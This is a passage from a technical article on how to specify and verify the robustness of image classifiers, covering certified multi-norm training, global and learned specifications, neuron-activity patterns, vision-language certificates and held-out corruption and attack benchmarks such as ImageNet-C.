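In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) had found similar problems with rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. For each MNIST digit and CIFAR-10 photograph, they tried 775 combinations and counted the image as correct only if the network classified all of them correctly. An ordinary MNIST network scored 26.0%, and one trained against pixel noise scored 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, the same training raised the score from 2.8% to 6.0%. They concluded that robustness to pixel noise and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely independent.

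Training for some properties lowers accuracy only slightly, though. Training a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised its accuracy on worst-case rotations and shifts from 2.8% to 69.2%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 92.6% to 91.3%.

### What has improved since 2019

Accuracy under attack has improved slowly, by about two to four percentage points in seven years. *S2O* (2026) compares training methods on CIFAR-10 by the share of images on which a network withstands l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks. With an l-infinity radius of 2/255, a 2019 method scores 56.4%, a 2024 method 59.1% and the newest 59.9%. With an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and a larger l2 radius, the scores are 35.6%, 37.1% and 37.5%.

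One possible reason is that a single set of weights has to handle every kind of change. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built a network with specialised parts and trained it to choose among them for each input. Its accuracy against all three kinds of attack was higher than that of the best earlier method they tested, by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on a collection of larger photographs.

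Researchers have made more progress on proofs. Certified training trains a network to be easy to verify, and Tramèr and Boneh had suggested extending it to several kinds of change. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) does this with a group of methods called CURE. One version computes bounds for an l-infinity ball and an l2 ball around each training image and trains on whichever gives the worse result. It also keeps the safety margins for the two balls similar on images the network already provably gets right, so that improving robustness in one ball reduces it less in the other.

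These are their results on CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 1 for l1:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified, l-infinity | Certified, l2 | Certified, all three balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| l2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 26.3% |
| CURE, starting from the l-infinity network | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 29.3% |

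Training from scratch looks like the better choice. Compared with l-infinity training, it lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.3 points and raises the share certified for all three balls from 3.5% to 26.3%. Starting from the l-infinity network raises that share by another three points but lowers ordinary accuracy by a further 9.3 points. Both networks misclassify at least half of the unaltered photographs, which would rule them out for most products.

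Accuracy falls much less on easier tasks. On MNIST, CURE raised the share of digits certified for all three balls from 38.5% to 70.5%, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.7% to 98.0%.

The CIFAR-10 networks also gained some robustness to geometric changes, which they had not been trained for. When Jiang and colleagues tried to certify them for three sets of small changes, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees, certified robustness averaged 28.1% for the l-infinity network and 34.9% for the best version of CURE. But a network trained for geometric changes did not become robust to the norm balls.

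Faster verifiers would not remove the need for a shortlist, because properties compete. Even if a team could check a hundred properties instantly, it would still have to decide which ones to train for and how much ordinary accuracy to sacrifice.

### A few deep guarantees or many shallow ones

With a fixed budget, a team might prove two properties over the full range of operating conditions or ten over narrow ranges.

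One argument for depth is that a shallow proof may not cover the conditions of use. If a camera can tilt by 5 degrees, a proof for 1 degree leaves out most of the tilts that occur. A team that concentrates on a few properties also has more resources to verify combinations, and the mixtures Tramèr and Boneh tried show how damaging those can be. A shorter list also creates fewer conflicts in training.

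The argument for verifying several kinds of change is that robustness to one is weak evidence of robustness to another. In the taxiing study, widening the brightness range from 0.1 to 0.5 exposed another 115 fragile pictures, while noise of up to 0.05 exposed 325. A team that had checked only brightness would have thoroughly tested a change the network already handled well.

Breadth is more useful early, when the team is looking for weaknesses. Counterexamples are often quick to find, and if the network fails at 1 degree of rotation, the team doesn't need to attempt a proof for 5. But a proof for 1 degree doesn't show that the network is robust at 5, so depth matters more once people intend to rely on the network. A sensible plan is to check every candidate property over a narrow range, then spend most of the budget on the few whose violation would do the most harm.

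### Signs of a bad shortlist

The worst sign is that properties were chosen because the network passed them. Someone who wanted to make the taxiing network look robust could report only brightness and contrast changes of up to 0.1. Every proof would be correct, and the success rates would be 98% and 96%. Choosing the range after seeing the results would work just as well, since the success rate for contrast falls from 96% at γ = 0.1 to 73% at 0.5 and 21% at 0.9. Readers can compare these rates because Elboher and colleagues published the poor results along with the good ones.

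A team can guard against this by fixing the properties and their ranges before it first runs the verifier. It may still drop a property later, as the aircraft engineers could justify doing with property 2, but it should record the result and the reason. Reviewers should ask to see the failures. If there are none, the network may be unusually good, but more likely the ranges were too easy or somebody removed the properties that failed.

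A long list can also be mostly redundant. Ten brightness properties with limits from 0.01 to 0.1 are equivalent to the 0.1 property alone, because it implies the other nine. Removing every property that another one implies shows how many separate requirements the list contains.

An average over properties can also hide failures. The CIFAR-10 network trained only for l2 has an average certified accuracy of 28% over the l2 and l-infinity balls, but no image satisfies both properties. If ten properties each hold for 95% of images, all ten might hold for 95% of images or for only 50%. The summary should therefore give the share of images that satisfy the whole list.

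It should also count every test image. The 98% figure for brightness excludes images that the taxiing network misclassified or whose analysis timed out. For 80% of all 1,342 test images, the network's answer was correct and was proven not to change under brightness shifts of up to 0.1.

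## Broader properties that replace many narrow ones

A shortlist makes local robustness proofs practical, but it doesn't help with new images or with changes that nobody has a formula for. Some researchers therefore state properties that cover all inputs. Others train a network to describe things they can't define mathematically, such as fog or a stop sign.

### Properties of all inputs

The simplest version of *global robustness* requires any two images that are close together to receive the same class. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that this forces a network to assign every image the same class. Suppose "close" means that no pixel differs by more than 0.1, and someone fades a picture of a 7 into a picture of a 1 in ten equal steps. No pixel changes by more than 0.1 in any step, so each picture must receive the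 same class as the one before it, and the network has to classify the 1 as a 7.

One repair is to limit changes in the scores instead of changes in the class. If two images differ by at most ε at every pixel, no score may differ by more than δ. The scores can still change a lot over many small steps, so the network can tell a 7 from a 1. Another repair gives the network an extra answer that means "too close to call". Two neighbouring images must then receive the same class unless at least one of them gets the extra answer.

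Boetius and Leue also consider *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits how steeply the scores can change. With distances measured by the largest difference in any pixel or score, the requirement is:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖, for all x₁ and x₂

For the four-pixel network from earlier, K is 10. The example image scores 0.2, so its class stays the same if every pixel changes by less than 0.02, which matches the earlier result. The same K applies to all images. If a new image scores 1.5, its class stays the same for changes below 0.15, and checking this takes one run of the network and one division. With several classes, the winning score can fall while another rises, so if the winning score leads by M, the class stays the same for changes below M/(2K).

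One proof about K can therefore replace any number of proofs about single images. But K depends on where the network's output changes fastest across the whole input space, and that may be among images of pure noise. The guaranteed radius for an ordinary photograph can then be much smaller than the true one.

Like local robustness, these properties hold for a network that gives every image the same answer, even if that answer is "too close to call". All three versions also measure distance pixel by pixel, so a global property removes the need to list the images to check but doesn't shorten the list of changes to check.

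Monotonicity is another global property, and it is easy to misstate. Boetius and Leue intend to require that one output not rise when one input feature rises, but their printed formula compares any two inputs without requiring their other features to be equal. Applied to house prices and floor area, the same formula would require two houses of equal size to receive the same price, whatever their location or condition, because each counts as "at least as large" as the other. This error in the specification would make a verifier reject every useful network.

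Boetius and Leue build one large network to check a global property with ordinary verification tools. Its first part produces a pair of inputs, such as two images at most ε apart. Two copies of the classifier process the pair, and a final part computes a number that is negative if the outputs violate the property. A verifier then only has to prove that this number is never negative. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, but they note that researchers in 2017 had found global robustness infeasible to verify.

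*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SABRE, a verifier that tracks the difference between the two copies of a network at every neuron. This can give much tighter limits than bounding each copy separately. The four-pixel network's score ranges from −5.4 to 4.6 over all possible images, so separate bounds allow the two copies to differ by 10. If no pixel differs by more than 0.01, tracking the difference directly gives a limit of 0.1. Where the bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem according to whether a neuron's value is larger in the first copy or the second.

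They tried 817 problems, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. An existing method, RaVeN, solved some of them without any splitting:

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Solved after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| German traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 |

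Together they solved 319 problems, or 39%, on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons. For the aircraft networks, the properties covered regions of the operating range. The "global" properties for images covered a much smaller region, because Fukuda and colleagues only compared pairs of images inside a box around a chosen seed image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the box had a radius of at most 12/256, or about 0.05. A new handwritten digit would normally lie outside the box, so these results don't yet remove the need to list images.

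### Learning the change from examples

To specify a change without a formula, one can collect pairs of pictures that show the same thing before and after it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a network g on such pairs. It takes the original image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a changed image. The perturbation set is:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

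Wong and Kolter used a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress the difference between two pictures into a few numbers, z, and to rebuild the second picture from them. The numbers in z work like the angle in a rotation, except that training determines how they change the picture. Wong and Kolter trained the network on rotated and skewed digits, on CIFAR-10 photographs with common kinds of damage, and on scenes photographed under different lighting.

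They also proposed two measures of the set's quality, both computed on pairs the generator has never seen. The first is the error between the real changed picture and the closest member of the set. The second is the average error of members drawn at random. For lighting, the first was 0.006 and the second was 0.049.

The first measure alone would be a poor guide, because a set containing every possible image has zero error. The second penalises such a set, but it is an average, so a few absurd pictures would barely affect it, even though a verifier has to cover them too. The small error of 0.006 may also matter. If it is a mean squared error on pixel values between 0 and 1, the closest generated picture differs from the real photograph by about 0.08 at a typical pixel. That is more than twice the common radius of 8/255, so a proof for the generated pictures does not strictly cover the photograph.

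In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) put such a generator in front of the classifier. The verifier then analyzes the two as one network with input z, much as attaching a brightness formula leaves b as the only input. The property is that the combined network gives the correct class for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

Image generators usually end in a curved function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes every number into the range of a pixel, but many verifiers accept only functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues enclose the curve between straight lines and attempt the proof. If the verifier returns a counterexample that the real network doesn't produce, they tighten the lines around that point and try again. They verified robustness to changes such as scale and blur on MNIST, and brightness and fog on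 CIFAR-10.

The limit on z is hard to interpret because you can't tell from δ = 1 how thick the fog is. Wu and colleagues' generator also rescales z separately for each picture, so the same δ can allow more fog in one photograph than in another. Someone still has to look at generated pictures to decide where the range should end.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) makes the parameters easier to understand. Its system, GCERT, looks for directions in a generator's latent space that correspond to a recognisable change, such as a weather effect or a different artistic style. Moving along one direction should change only that feature, and do so gradually. The perturbation set is then much simpler than a high-dimensional ball. For geometric changes, GCERT's description of the set was about 60% tighter than the best earlier ones.

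Pairs of pictures are also sometimes hard to get. A photographer can switch a lamp on and off, but can't add or remove fog. Software produced the damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, so a generator trained on them learns to imitate the software's formulas. This is useful for testing the method, but the resulting specification still depends on formulas written by hand.

### A second network inside the property

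A learned network can also recognise the situation in which a requirement applies. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, want to state that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears. They train a second network g whose only task is to detect stop signs, and call it a *specification network*. If f is the network that controls the car, the property becomes:

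for every image x: g(x) = yes ⇒ f(x) = decelerate

This single property covers every stop sign that g recognises, whatever its size, angle or surroundings. The verifier treats f and g as one set of equations and searches for an image that g classifies as a stop sign but for which f does not produce the required output.

Xie and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which g detects one class and the classifier must then name that class. They used small networks on MNIST digits and on German traffic signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. The MNIST classifiers failed in every case where the verifier finished, while every traffic-sign classifier passed for the ten classes tested.

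The passes are surprising because the property covers every possible image, including noise, on which the two networks were not trained to agree. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains the passes. They could also occur because some detectors hardly ever output "yes". If g never does, the property is true of every classifier, including one that fails to recognize stop signs. A second run of the verifier can rule out this case by finding at least one image for which g outputs "yes", and it would help to check that g does so for most real pictures of the class.

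They also used a specification network to keep the verifier from returning noise as counterexamples. This network was an *autoencoder*, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, usually poorly if the image is unlike those it was trained on. Their property applied only where the rebuilt image was close to the original. Without this condition, the counterexamples looked like static and none resembled a digit, but the ones they show with it were much more like handwriting. Engineers can learn from these failures, although the condition doesn't define what a realistic image is.

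Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had already tried a related idea on an Audi network that reads camera images and outputs the next point the car should drive to. The network was too large to verify as a whole, so the team trained a small detector for "the road bends strongly to the right" on values from one of the network's last layers. The verifier then had to analyse only the detector and the layers after that one.

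Allowing those values to be anything would have included cases that no road produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the values' ranges on training images from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany and assumed that the values would stay within those ranges. A monitor in the car can check this assumption while driving and warn when it fails. Under this assumption, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead on such a bend, which would be a more plausible mistake.

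The method also failed for traffic in the neighbouring lanes. A detector for that traffic did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information not needed for steering. A detector that reads the network's internal values can only describe things those values still represent, so it would be hard to write a property about pedestrians for a network that fails to detect them. A stop-sign detector that reads the camera image directly doesn't have this limitation, but it makes the verification problem larger.

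### Patterns of neuron activity

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, use the network's internal values even more directly. They first found that, for each digit, even the two most similar MNIST images differed by well over 0.05 at some pixel. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, so proofs around the training images covered none of the test images.

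Their alternative, like the method for mining statements about the aircraft networks, looks for patterns of neuron activity shared by inputs with the same answer. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive. To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run all the training images of a 1 through the network and keep each neuron that is active for at least 99% of them or inactive for at least 99%. The precondition is that an image produces this pattern, and the postcondition is that the network answers "1". Existing verifiers can easily handle this precondition because a ReLU is linear once its state is fixed.

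The required share determines how many images the property covers:

| Share of training images that must agree on a neuron | Test images of a 1 that fit the pattern (of 1,135) | Other test digits that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

A lower share puts more neurons in the pattern, so an image has to meet more conditions. At 99%, the verifier proved the property for every input that fits the pattern. That pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1, while the regions around training images cover none. At 100%, the pattern was too loose. Even when Geng and colleagues also required the input to lie within 0.2 of one particular image, the verifier could rule out only two of the nine wrong answers.

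Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could be a candidate definition of the digit 1 that a machine can check. But the definition comes from the network it is meant to test. Suppose someone alters a 1 slightly and the network classifies it as an 8. The altered image no longer fits the pattern, so the property still holds and the verifier reports no fault. A local robustness check around the original image would have exposed the mistake.

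The proof is also of limited use for judging a single new image. If the image fits the pattern, the proof guarantees that the network answers "1", but running the network already shows that. The evidence that this answer is *correct* is statistical and comes from the test data, in which none of the 8,865 other digits fitted the pattern. The verifier has not proved that the answer is correct. A product could still use this evidence by trusting answers for images that fit a pattern and treating the rest with suspicion.

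Patterns seem weaker for photographs. On CIFAR-10, no neuron pattern held for all the training images of a class, so Geng and colleagues used looser agreement and combined the patterns with norm balls. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the original, they verified three of seven images that had failed before. However, each proof ruled out only one wrong class, and the pattern excluded the difficult parts of the ball, so a larger radius obtained this way is not comparable with an ordinary one.

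### Naming the change in words

A *vision-language model* turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, and is trained so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. It classifies a photograph by choosing the phrase, such as "a photo of a samosa", whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) use the same mechanism to specify a change in plain English.

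One of their examples is a photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, and the change is "triangular". The construction has four steps:

1. The model computes embeddings for two phrases that differ only in the word that names the change, one for ordinary gyoza and one for triangular gyoza. These two embeddings span a plane.
2. The photograph's embedding splits into a part within the plane and a part at right angles to it.
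3. The part within the plane turns towards the target phrase by an angle φ. The other part stays as it was, so that the rest of the picture's content should not change.
4. For each pair of labels, the lead of one over the other is A·cos φ + B·sin φ + C, where A, B and C are constants. Solving for the angles at which this equals zero gives every point where the answer can change.

The result is exact and requires no search. If 0 is the original photograph and 1 is the full change to "triangular", the model's output is "gyoza" up to 0.77 and "samosa" after that. For "soft", the output changes from "gyoza" to "dumplings" at 0.63. For "on a plate", it stays "gyoza" throughout.

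Specifying a new property takes only a new phrase, whereas a generator needs training data for each change. The certificate shows where the label changes, but a person still has to decide whether it changes too early. Samosas are triangular, so a sufficiently triangular gyoza may deserve the label "samosa", and "dumplings" is not a wrong label for gyoza.

An embedding 0.77 of the way to "triangular" also may not match any real picture. Yang and colleagues tested the match by comparing their results with sequences of pictures that show the change gradually. For each sequence, they measured how far the two methods disagreed on the share of the range over which the label stayed the same. On generated pictures, the average disagreement was below 10 percentage points for every kind of change. On real pictures, it ranged from zero to 26.8 points, with the largest disagreement for changes of viewpoint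 in photographs of aircraft. Some of the zeros are weak evidence of a match, because the label never changed in the reference pictures.

The real sequences are not fully independent evidence, because Yang and colleagues used the vision-language model to order the photographs by how triangular or how soft their subjects are. If the model represents a word's meaning incorrectly, the same error can affect both the certificate and the test.

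They do offer a safety margin. If an embedding along the path is wrong by at most a distance δ, the label is still guaranteed as long as its lead over each other label exceeds δ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings. In their experiments they chose δ themselves, because measuring the true mismatch would have required extra labelling. Larger values left less of the range certified. Anyone relying on such a certificate would have to measure δ first.

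### Whether the problem has only moved

A common objection to all these learned descriptions is that the guarantee depends on the learned part being correct, and that part has no specification of its own. Nobody can prove that a stop-sign detector is right if a stop sign can't be defined in pixels, and a third network that checked the detector would need checking too.

The objection is correct about proof, but how much it matters depends on the kind of error in the generator. If a fog generator also produces pictures that look nothing like fog, the classifier may fail on them, and the verifier then returns a counterexample. Wu and colleagues point out that an engineer can inspect it to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. But if the generator leaves out thick fog, the proof can succeed even if the classifier fails on thick fog, and there is no counterexample to inspect.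 Their reply therefore works when the description is too broad but not when it is too narrow, which is the dangerous case.

Finding out whether a description is too narrow requires a separate test. Wong and Kolter propose testing a generator by collecting new pictures of fog and measuring how closely it can reproduce them. A detector can be tested by counting its misses. If a stop-sign detector recognises all of 3,000 randomly chosen pictures of stop signs, its miss rate on pictures of that kind is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The property then covers nearly all such pictures, and the proof about the controller holds for each picture that the detector recognises.

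Cheng and colleagues define γ as the share of all images that show the condition but that the detector misses, and conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Suppose one image in twenty shows a strong right-hand bend, and the detector misses 2% of those. Then γ is only 0.1%, although the proof leaves out one bend in fifty. For a rare and dangerous condition, the miss rate among images that show it is less misleading than γ. Neither number is much use against an attacker, who can search for a sticker that the detector has never seen.

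Testing a stop-sign detector is worthwhile because many companies could share it, and fixing a fault that one of them found would improve everyone's specification. Xie and colleagues suggest public collections of specification networks, or reference networks from regulators and inspection bodies. They also advise training the detector on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different design, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. The two could still share a mistake if, for example, neither set of training photographs includes signs covered in snow.

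This defence suits some methods better than others. A neuron pattern belongs to one set of weights, so it can't be reused on other networks or after retraining. A term like "triangular" is easy to share, but its meaning depends on the model that computes its embedding. Stop-sign detectors and fog generators work on images, so they can still be used when the classifier is replaced.

Hand-written formulas also require some trust, since a formula can leave out thick fog just as a generator can. But an engineer can read a formula for brightness in a few seconds, while nobody can understand a generator by reading its weights. A learned generator adds uncertainty for little benefit when a good formula already exists, as it does for rotation. If there is no good formula, using a tested generator is better than leaving the change off the list, provided that its test results accompany the proof.

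## Testing for changes that are not on the list

However a team builds its list, it doesn't know what it left out. It can estimate how much the omissions matter by setting aside some of the changes it knows about, training the network without them, and then testing the network on them. If the network handles the changes it was trained on but fails on the ones set aside, it will probably also fail on changes that nobody has listed.

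### Holding some changes back

Developers already keep some photographs out of training and use them to measure accuracy on new images. The same idea works for kinds of change. The makers of a road-sign reader could proceed like this:

1. List every change that software can produce, including those that cost too much to verify.
2. Sort the changes into families, such as noise, blur and objects that cover part of the picture.
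3. Before training starts, set aside whole families. These are the *held-out* transformations, and ideally someone outside the training team looks after them.
4. Train and verify the network using the other changes.
5. Train a reference network of the same design in the ordinary way. Adjust the strength of the changes until it makes about as many errors on the held-out group as on the listed group.
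6. Run both networks on both groups, using the same test images.

The fifth step matters because the held-out changes might be harder than the listed ones. Suppose the reference network misclassifies 40% of the pictures in each group, while the finished network misclassifies 15% of the listed group and 35% of the held-out group. Training removed 25 points of error from the listed changes and 5 points from the held-out changes, so a fifth of the improvement carried over. If the reference network had misclassified 40% of the listed group and 60% of the held-out group, the same final scores would mean that training had removed 25 points from both.

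A small gap isn't always good news. The network may be bad at everything, or the held-out changes may closely resemble the listed ones.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes. Networks trained on one kind of distortion classified photographs with that distortion far more accurately than people did. The training sometimes slightly improved their accuracy on other distortions and sometimes reduced it.

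Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on every distortion except one of the two noises. These networks did well on all eight distortions they had seen, but training on one noise hardly helped with the other. They scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, where guessing gives about 6% and a network trained on that noise scores above 70%.

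### The standard corruptions and some less familiar ones

Most tests of this kind use ImageNet-C, one of the two collections from which Hu and colleagues took their transformations. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying fifteen kinds of damage to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths:

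| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

A network's score for each corruption is the sum of its error rates at the five strengths, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The *mean corruption error* is the average of these scores over all fifteen corruptions, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7. On undamaged photographs it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so its relative advantage was smaller on damaged ones.

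The benchmark uses randomly generated snow and noise, without searching for the examples that would cause the most errors. A good score therefore shows that a network performs well under typical damage, but it doesn't rule out failure in the worst case.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the fifteen corruptions and ask them to state clearly if they did. They also made four extra corruptions, one for each category. *BIRD* (2025) uses these as a held-out set, training networks to withstand the standard corruptions and then testing them on speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. This is convenient, but the four extra corruptions may resemble the standard ones too closely for the test to reveal much.

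In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on photographs overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. The networks became much better at recognising pictures with motion blur, although no blur had appeared in training, because overlaid copies look rather like blur. To test how a network handles unfamiliar changes, it is therefore not enough to leave the exact test corruption out of training, because the training images may still resemble it.

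To measure resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x). For a transformation t, they calculated:

average over many images x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

Two transformations are similar if they change these numbers in much the same way. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on 512 combinations of nine basic changes. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, a network's error was strongly related to the distance between the corruption and the most similar change seen in training. Brightness was one of the exceptions. A team could use this distance to sort its changes into families, since the two noises show that judging by eye can mislead.

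They then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, at strengths that gave an ordinary network about the same error on both sets. They fixed the selection method before looking at how other networks did. Here are the error rates for some training methods that add altered pictures:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Share of improvement that carried over |
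|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on the standard benchmark. But on the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to patches of the training images, lost almost all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. AugMix combines several kinds of changes to each image, so its training images are more likely to include something similar to a new corruption.

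The new corruptions were not harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as a different design or more data. Three made fewer errors on the new set, and the other two had error rates at most 1.1 points higher.

### Attacks that nobody trained for

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) provides nineteen attacks that change an image visibly and search for versions of the change that make a classifier fail. One adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes added to the image, another overlays rings like wood grain, and a third covers the picture with coloured polygons. The main score is a network's average accuracy under eight of these attacks, and developers may not use any of the eight in training.

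| Network | Unaltered images | l-infinity attack, radius 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained against l-infinity attacks | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained against l2 attacks | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The network trained against l-infinity attacks withstood the polygons on only 0.7% of images, so reporting only its 38.9% would give readers much too favourable a picture. ConvNeXt-V2-large failed every time under the l-infinity attack but did almost twice as well as that network against the unforeseen ones. The comparison shows that the l-infinity score is a poor guide to performance against unforeseen attacks. It doesn't show that l-infinity training is useless, because ConvNeXt-V2-large is a larger, newer network with more training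 data.

These figures come from a later revision of the paper. The original version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used six unforeseen attacks and a score that compares each network with the best one trained against the same attack. Raising the l-infinity training radius from 8 to 32 increased the score against l-infinity attacks from 82.6 to 88.1, which a team that measured only this listed attack would have seen as progress. However, the score against the unforeseen attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8.

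Adding a second attack to the training list hardly helped. Training against l2 attacks alone gave an unforeseen score of 50.7, and training against l2 and l-infinity together gave 50.9 but took twice the computation. On CIFAR-10, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues that learns noise for several norm balls helped more, reaching 51.1% compared with 21.4% for their baseline. The true benefit may be much smaller, because other CIFAR-10 networks in the same paper reached 41 to 46% after training against a single norm ball. Mixing other pictures into the training images raised the accuracy of an l-infinity-trained network from 37.3% to 45.1%.

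### Identical training, different weaknesses

A held-out test can also give different results for two networks that look interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test images. Such a procedure does not determine how those networks differ on other images.

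In one experiment, 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On strongly pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so the best and worst networks were probably about ten points apart. Neither accuracy on ordinary images nor accuracy on a different corruption reliably predicted which networks would do well on a given corruption.

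They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger network first trained on a much larger set of photographs. Its average accuracy on pixelated images was far higher, at 55.5%, and the copies differed less. But on low-contrast images the standard deviation in accuracy was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50, so the larger network and extra data had not removed the problem.

The same thing happened with a medical system that looks for eye disease in retinal photographs. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test images but varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data. Two copies also differed markedly in how well their stated probabilities matched the true frequency of disease, but only for the new camera.

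A robustness result therefore applies only to one set of weights. If a team retrains the same design on the same photographs, it has to repeat both the proofs and the tests. If it trains ten copies and keeps the one that does best on the held-out changes, it needs a second held-out group for an unbiased estimate, because the first group influenced the choice. Mintun and colleagues recommend such a split, with dissimilar transformations in the two groups.

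### Larger models and broader training data

Newer models do much better on the standard corruptions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the models in its comparison. But many models now learn from huge collections of web pictures, which already contain blur, fog and JPEG damage. The fifteen corruptions are therefore not held out for these models, and it is no longer clear what the benchmark measures.

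Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They tested 58 image models, and also trained one large model on the new distortions to find out how much information survives in the pictures. With 16 classes to choose from, that model had scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs:

| Distortion | Before training on the distortions | After |
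|---|---|---|
| Small pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The model scored an average of 57% on distortions it had not trained on and 88% after training on them, a gap of about 30 points. In the 2018 experiment with missing noise, the corresponding gap was nearly 60 points. The comparison is rough because the distortions are different, but people's lead over the models also shrank. In 2018, people were more robust than three leading networks to nearly every distortion. In 2025, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of the new distortions. The models were far ahead on stickers, shapes and checkerboards, while people still did better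 on the strongest vertical lines.

Models that answer questions about pictures vary too, and which one is most robust depends on the task. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) covers 49 kinds of corruption and compares each model's errors with those of a reference model. Qwen3-VL-30B was the most robust on one set of questions, with 62.9% as many errors as the reference, and InternVL3.5-14B was the most robust on another, with 85.0%. These percentages aren't comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7, which uses AlexNet as the reference.

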